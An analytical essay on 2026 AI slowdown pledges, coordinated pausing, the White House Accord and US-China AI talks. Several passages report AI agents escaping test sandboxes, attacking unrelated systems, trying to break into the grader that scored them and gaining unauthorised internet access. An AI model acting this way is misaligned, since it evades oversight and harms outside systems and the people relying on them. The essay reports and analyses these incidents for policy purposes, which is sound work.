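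On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic was still working out the finding's implications. Even if the finding makes the appendix apply, the company must still decide which of the three situations, if any, it is in.

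### One careless release and three companies

Suppose companies A, B and C each face 100 serious attempts a year to misuse their models, and each blocks 90 percent of them. Ten get through at each company, or 30 in all. A fourth developer, D, then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, which leads to another 500 harmful uses a year and raises the total to 530.

The first three companies each have a clause that lets them weaken their safeguards after such a release, provided this raises total harmful uses by no more than 10 percent. Company A's filters annoy paying customers by also stopping harmless requests, so it wants to block only 50 percent of attempts. That would allow 40 more harmful uses, a rise of 7.5 percent, which its clause permits. Company B does the same calculation from the new total of 570 and gets 7.0 percent, and Company C starts from 610 and gets 6.6 percent.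 All three have followed their own rules, but the harmful uses of their models have risen from 30 to 150.

| Rule after D's release | Harmful uses through A, B and C | Total, including D |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody weakens safeguards | 30 | 530 |
| Each company does its own calculation | 150 | 650 |
| All publish their changes and count from 530 | 70 | 570 |
| Nobody may block less than 80 percent | 60 | 560 |

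Under the third rule, A can still make its change, but B's would bring the combined rise to 15 percent, so B and C have to stay where they are. Disclosure works here only because the companies also agree to count from the same starting point. Without that agreement, B could read A's announcement and treat the higher total as the new starting point. But each company would want to use up a shared allowance before the others did.

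A fixed floor is simpler and works even if the companies don't communicate. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival sets a relative floor. That condition would make no difference in this example, because D blocks nothing and a 50 percent filter is therefore more protective.

Disclosure also guards against mistakes. A might believe that D's model was as dangerous as its own when it was much weaker. If A had to publish its evidence first, outsiders could correct it before B and C followed. Otherwise, A and B might each justify keeping their weaker safeguards by pointing to the other, even after D's model turned out to be harmless.

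The example assumes that people who want to misuse A's model do not switch to D's. If they could all switch, A's filters would protect nobody and removing them would do no extra harm. This is the best argument for such clauses, and it is strongest when anyone can download D's model. It is weaker when D's model is hard to obtain or less capable than A's at the relevant task.

These clauses probably do little to deter a careless release, because retaliation deters only if it would hurt the company that made the release. When A weakens its filters, D may lose some customers who disliked A's restrictions, but most of the harm falls on the public.

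### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies dropping the pause by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and influence policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though the company has taken some smaller steps alone.

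These rules reflect the same fear of the sucker's payoff. States that held back feared for their own security, but Anthropic claims that everyone would be worse off if it fell behind. That claim assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, which any company can believe about itself. It also assumes that the others would not pause too. The Soviet Union suffered no lasting damage from Gorbachev's unanswered pause of 1985, but a company that paused for as long in 2026 would probably lose far more ground.

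Critics answer that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because a company with a comfortable lead can stop anyway without falling behind. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. But he also thinks withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly later or changing it just before a release. GovAI's first reaction was also rather negative.

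The critics are right that the new policy gives up the main purpose of the old one, which was to bind the company when stopping would be expensive. How much protection was lost is less clear. Anthropic could rewrite the old policy at any time, and had warned that it might, so the policy was unlikely to restrain the company for long if a rival was about to overtake it. But the old promise did make abandoning a pause embarrassing, and some of that pressure is gone.

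### A scheme in which the others pause too

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes nearly the opposite of these clauses. Under its scheme, a dangerous finding at one company would require the others to stop related work as well.

The scheme has five steps. Developers or outside testers first check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research. The other developers are then notified and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only once the models reach a safety threshold, which might be higher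 than the one that triggered the pause.

This would change the incentives for a company that finds something alarming. Acting alone, it would pay for its honesty by falling behind, but if the others stop too, it keeps roughly the same position. Rivals would also gain nothing by rushing out a similar model. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause:

| Version | Who checks that developers have paused | Who decides when work can resume |
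|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

They liked the voluntary version least, because money and prestige might outweigh public pressure. A contract would be more binding, but a developer could still pay the penalty and carry on, and such agreements might breach antitrust law. They thought the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable. Developers might still resist giving one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars, particularly if its tests involved subjective judgement.

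Nobody has settled how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another company's model must be for the pause to cover it. A threshold that is too low will keep stopping the industry over false alarms, and one that is too high may trigger the pause too late. Where companies use different auditors, a company that has fallen behind might even welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

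The scheme also does little about a developer that refuses to join. In the earlier example, A, B and C could all pause after D's release while D carried on. Anthropic's objection to one developer pausing alone would then apply to all three. A scheme covering most leading developers would still help, because its members would have less reason to fear one another. But they would have to judge how long they could wait for D.

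In 2023 the two researchers thought only one organisation, ARC Evals, could serve as the shared auditor. ARC Evals, now called METR, has since reviewed Anthropic's August report with access to unpublished data. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR cannot order Anthropic or its competitors to stop.

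## The AI slowdown pledges of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a careful company that stopped alone would only fall behind. Nine months later it put off its next big training run anyway, without waiting for a rival to do the same. In between, the leading American developers issued statements, made promises and carried out some real delays:

| When | Who | What | Kind |
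|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did | Statement |
| July | OpenAI | Pause in training after a security incident | Action |
| Soon afterwards | More than 1,100 AI workers | Petition for tools to pace AI development, endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic | Statement |
| September | Anthropic | Lasting access for outside evaluators | Promise, with work under way by November |
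| September | OpenAI | Delay in training its most powerful models | Action |
| 29 September | Six companies | White House accord on safety controls | Promise |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Next pretraining run delayed by at least six weeks | Action |
| 30 November | Anthropic | 14-day wait before new models help with capabilities research | Promise |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Call for shared standards and limits on superintelligence | Statement |

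Anthropic's June statement describes a stag hunt, where reassurance may be enough to bring about restraint. But it only predicts Anthropic's own conduct, which is weaker than a commitment.

The companies had begun to worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A Fudan University commentary on an Anthropic document reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as two years earlier. The trend was clear, although, as the commentary notes, lines of code are a poor measure of output.

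### Escapes from the test environment

Developers test risky abilities in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems. In July an unreleased OpenAI model found a gap in its sandbox and posted to a public code repository, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. OpenAI then disclosed that an agent running on another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped during an internal evaluation and called the breach "unprecedented".

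The case that alarmed other developers most involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive described it in a September essay. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

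The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol. It asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given place. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within hours.

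The petition asked for the means of slowing down, so a company could endorse it without slowing down itself. OpenAI's position was also unclear. Days before the petition, nearly every major technology company had signed an open letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, OpenAI joined after a short delay and Anthropic did not sign. The two causes are in tension because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can no longer control how fast other people build on it.

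### Three steps towards a slower race

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave no calculation to support this worry, which assumes that models would become more capable without becoming better behaved.

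He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

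Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of the other frontier developers. None of the three steps would halt training. Amodei argued that a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could now use an extra year or two to find out why.

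That addresses an old complaint that nobody knows what to do with the time a pause provides. It also provides a standard for judging the steps that followed, since a year or two is far more than any developer has yet offered.

### What embedded evaluators would do

Outside testers usually get limited time with a model that is finished or close to release, whereas embedded evaluators would stay at the company. They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned, meaning that they behave as people intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei named METR, which reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, as the kind of organisation he had in mind, and called embedding evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable.

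The most important facts about a slowdown are inside the company. Someone with an employee's access could see whether a training run had started, how many chips it was using and which model the researchers used to write their code. An outside tester who saw only the finished model could at best guess at these things.

The arrangement also eases the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspectors who can verify compliance can also learn too much about the state they inspect. The evaluators work for neither rival, so they could tell other companies that a pledge had been kept without revealing how the model was built. But everyone would have to trust them with extremely valuable secrets, and the evaluators would have to avoid growing too close to the people they worked beside.

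Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison makes the voluntary version look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor has the government's backing, while evaluators invited by a company have only the access and powers it grants them. In the November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring such access at every frontier developer, and wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

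### OpenAI's second delay and the White House Accord

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The July pause also followed a failure at OpenAI, and neither delay shows that OpenAI was responding to a rival's restraint. Anthropic's September promise was a response to OpenAI's accident rather than its restraint, since Amodei urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

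Outsiders also find it harder to monitor a pause in AI development than a pause in nuclear testing. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and again in 1987, other countries' instruments could record the explosions. A training run restarts inside a data centre, and rivals mostly depend on the developer to tell them.

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Amodei. The text, which fits on about a page, bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and calls for four layers of control:

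- Each developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

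Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the clauses at length. The passage on hacking reflected events that summer at more than one company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no legal duties for now, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

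None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several were already in place at the companies that signed. Existing safeguards had not stopped the breach at Hugging Face. Amodei later wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That description is generous, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without having an employee's access or remaining at the company.

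The Accord does even less to reassure rivals. Its auditors report to a committee of each company's board, so Google would learn nothing from OpenAI's audit unless OpenAI chose to share it. Private audits therefore do not shorten the detection delay between rivals. They may still make each company safer, which was the Accord's stated aim.

Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Londono, writing at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier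 AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Trump said he was considering a ten-person safety committee.

OpenAI's conduct that day shows the pressures on these promises. While Brockman was signing for the company in Washington, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was introducing products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During his speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

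### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The delay differs in this respect from both of OpenAI's.

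The delay did not affect the models already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. This reassignment may set the company back for longer than the delay itself, because a company can make up for a late start by working harder afterwards only if it still has people assigned to the work.

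Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

The second measure is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, one after another, without people taking part or understanding the process. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a small first step. In the law he proposes, the wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it considerably.

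During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, so they give up only the improvement from one model to the next. This makes the rule bearable for a company that relies on AI to write most of its code. It will be hard to decide which models advance the frontier, and to separate safety research from capabilities research, because much research could serve both. For example, a tool for finding errors in training code makes a model both better behaved and cheaper to improve.

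Both steps fit Osgood's method quite well. Anthropic acted alone, called on others to follow, and kept the steps small enough that a rival's refusal would not ruin it. But it broke one of his rules by revealing the training delay only after it had begun, which gave rivals no chance to plan a matching delay.

OpenAI responded later the same day with an essay by Altman and Brockman. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. According to Lotz, this was a proposal for the whole industry, whereas Anthropic had announced a delay of its own. The essay may have been in preparation for weeks, so its timing is poor evidence that OpenAI was reciprocating. Google, Meta and xAI had promised to adopt the Accord's controls, which let each company choose its own pace. No Chinese developer signed the Accord.

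Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory describes how restraint spreads without any agreement. He says thousands of people have considered joining Anthropic, many of them because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down what made the difference, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do so. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. Such pressure could plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing safety tests, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up six weeks. The evidence for the theory is Amodei's own experience.

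### Six weeks' delay, two or three days' difference

The AI Futures Project estimated how much difference Anthropic's measures would make in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It used a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, running the model with and without each measure and comparing when AI reached certain abilities. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, each result is the median of a wide range.

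By this estimate, the delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The model treats the delay as a late start to one run while the rest of the company's research continues.

An example, which is not the project's own calculation, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. If the next model would let researchers work 7 percent faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days means they lose 42 × 0.07, or about three days of research. If it would make them 50 percent faster, they lose 21 days. The estimate therefore probably depends heavily on how much one new model helps, and a company that expects its next model to transform its research should expect its own delay to set it back further.

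A waiting period that applies to every new model has a larger effect. The project's medians are:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice that. It applies to each new model, and the delay grows as AI does more of the research. If each of six successive models made research 30 percent faster than the one before, waiting 14 days for each would set research back about 25 days in all.

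These figures depend on favourable assumptions. The 14-day result depends on the wait staying in place for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. The longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. One company's delay also cannot hold back a capability that a competitor reaches first.

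Gaining days was only part of Anthropic's aim, however. If it uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the benefit will last long after training begins. The forecast covers when dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how well prepared the company is when they do. That preparation is much harder to measure, and embedded evaluators would be best placed to judge it.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

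American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is generally free to slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to hold back better products is clearly open to challenge. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. In his September essay Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

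On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Rivals do not break the law by independently doing the same thing, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed with each other.

The suit raises a problem for reciprocal unilateral measures between companies. A public step that invites a response is ordinary diplomacy when governments do it, but a lawyer could describe a company's announcement as an offer and a rival's matching step as acceptance. Even a weak case might make executives more cautious about what they say, which would make it harder for one company to tell whether another would follow.

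Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right. The companies could probably agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities without much legal risk, since industries set technical standards all the time. An agreement on when to start training would be far riskier. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption in November, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with meetings like those the Accord calls for, but companies that wanted to agree on a common pace would still face legal risk.

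Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired, which helps explain why Amodei's second essay is largely about a bill. The bill would require the waiting period, risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and testing by the government or licensed organisations. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

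### Who gains if everyone slows down

Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger and of seeking rules that would suit it. The company has an interest in the outcome. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before announcing the delay. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That appeals to a company near the front, but one further back may see an attempt to keep the leaders ahead, much as the Soviet Union saw the nuclear testing pause of 1958 to 1961 as preserving an American lead.

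Some of what Anthropic has done doesn't fit this suspicion well. The six-week delay gives up part of its lead and binds nobody else. Amodei would also let individual states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from being sued for harm it causes. An incumbent looking for protection might be expected to oppose both positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both. He is less convinced by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up and sometimes doesn't.

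A slowdown would delay AI's benefits to the public. Amodei takes this objection seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a one-year delay who could otherwise have been saved. He replies that progress would still seem fast, and that slowing down makes it less likely that a disaster destroys the benefits altogether. The strength of his reply depends on how dangerous the next models are, which people disagree about. The objection is weak against the measures taken so far, because a delay of two or three days postpones few cures.

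### Whether the steps are large enough

The AI Futures Project objects from the other side. It supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and commends Amodei for setting out his views. But it thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

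Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. He and supporters of a pause disagree less about tactics than about how hard alignment is. If an extra year or two would be enough to solve it, as Amodei suggests, American companies could perhaps slow down for most of that time without falling behind China, but no lead would be long enough if it takes a decade.

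Amodei and the AI Futures Project also differ on what to limit. Amodei would block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because risk assessment is too immature to give clear answers about a particular model. It still accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, since the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the risks of its own work. A company could not argue its way past a cap, but a cap would slow safe research along with dangerous research.

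Amodei admits that leading lets Anthropic do more to raise other companies' safety standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic is running two races at once, on safety and on capabilities, and drawing its competitors into both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks the standard of safety at the top is still woefully inadequate, and particularly because Amodei concedes that a company in second place could still set an example.

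A six-week delay does little to answer that complaint, because Anthropic still intends to train the model in January. A more serious answer would be to extend the next delay until the embedded evaluators agreed that the company had met its higher standard. Anthropic currently sets the standard and decides when it has met it. Even under a much firmer rule, the American companies could slow down only for as long as their lead over China, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months at most. To slow down for longer, they would need an understanding between the two governments, which have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

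## The United States and China on AI: threats, signals and first agreements

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither has agreed to slow AI development. American writers disagree about how to get them to agree to that, and Chinese writers disagree about whether the Americans are sincere.

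### What the two governments have agreed

Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

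The Lima statement was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It covers only the final decision, so software might still report incoming missiles and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could keep formal control while relying on that software almost completely. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check.

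Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first exchange took place in September during a round of trade talks. Discussing AI alongside tariffs and chip exports gives each side something to bargain with, but it could also let a trade quarrel stop the safety talks.

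The two countries made their main commitments during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same wording, but with "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has AI. The difference hardly matters while the two sides are only talking, but it would matter in a treaty limiting "superintelligence", because specialists use the word for AI far beyond human ability and Trump uses it for AI in general.

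| When and where | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control; AI in early warning; any checks |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular AI dialogue | Any limit on AI development |
| September 2026, Washington | A channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what happens next |
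| November 2026, Shenzhen | People are always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to an American official | How much involvement is enough |

The last row comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement on television the day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima statement, but it calls for human involvement in decisions rather than human control over them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes'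 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What a hotline can do

Bessent said before the summit that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt warning through the incident channel could keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for one by the American government.

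A warning that an AI attack was accidental would help only if Beijing believed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of the serious AI attacks that reach one country from the other are accidents, and that the country responsible reports 80 percent of its accidents. If that country also falsely reports 10 percent of its deliberate attacks as accidents, a warning raises the chance that an attack was accidental from 20 to 67 percent. If it falsely reports half of them, the chance rises only to 29 percent.

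The hotline also changes how a government should interpret silence. In the first case, an attack without a warning has only a 5 percent chance of being an accident. A government that was slow to learn of a company's mistake could therefore look guiltier than it would without a hotline.

Two days before the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A China-US Focus commentary on the earlier Geneva talks questioned the value of such a hotline, given how past crisis channels between the two countries had worked. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum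 on crisis communication as soon as possible, and it may help with AI incidents as much as the AI channel itself.

### Chinese answers to the slowdown calls

China's official position is that the two governments should keep talking but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this position on 28 September, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China would have more allies at the UN than in a private deal with Washington, and Trump rejects global rules.

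In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, and the party could cite the same danger to argue for UN rules it would help write. Still, the essay weakens the common American argument that Chinese leaders don't take the risk seriously.

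The Chinese government is also preparing more rules at home. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The government had listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative programmes for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Standards that cover training could address loss of control better than checks on finished chatbots, but like the controls in the White House Accord, they would not necessarily slow developers down.

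Scholars have been more openly sceptical of the American calls. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responded to Anthropic's June statement, which had made any slowdown conditional on developers in several countries acting together. The commentary noted that Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing three days before the statement and released new models five days after it. It also objected that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that the technology would pass through several generations while governments negotiated, and that thousands of start-ups, laboratories and open-source groups would fall outside any deal.

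The last objection is the weakest. Most of those groups can't afford to train a frontier model, so a deal between the few developers who can would cover most of the immediate danger. The objection about hidden training is much harder to answer, and Anthropic had conceded that checking AI would be more difficult than checking nuclear weapons.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition. Xiao found it remarkable that the US and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

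Chinese companies have said less in public about slowing down than about chips. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. By early December no leading Chinese developer was known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay, though the delay was only a few days old.

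### How far ahead the United States is

Amodei's estimate that the United States leads by 6 to 12 months at most roughly matches one from Epoch AI, an outside research group. Epoch calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of between 4 and 14 months. Chinese state media and commentators, however, were claiming in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported.

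Some of the disagreement over how US and Chinese AI compare is about whether to count models that developers hold back from the public. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, so comparisons of public models miss it. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

A lead of a given length can also become a larger advantage as research speeds up. If progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a normal year, a six-month lead is a threefold advantage, and at double that pace it is a ninefold one. A government might then be less willing to give up six months in 2027 than it would have been in 2024.

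### Keeping the lead while talking

Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Since 2022 these controls have restricted Chinese access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If the controls preserve the American lead, American companies can give up some of it to work on safety.

US export controls on chips haven't stopped the talks so far. The United States tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still received Trump warmly. But the agreements to date require very little of either side. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls were still in dispute after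 the summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

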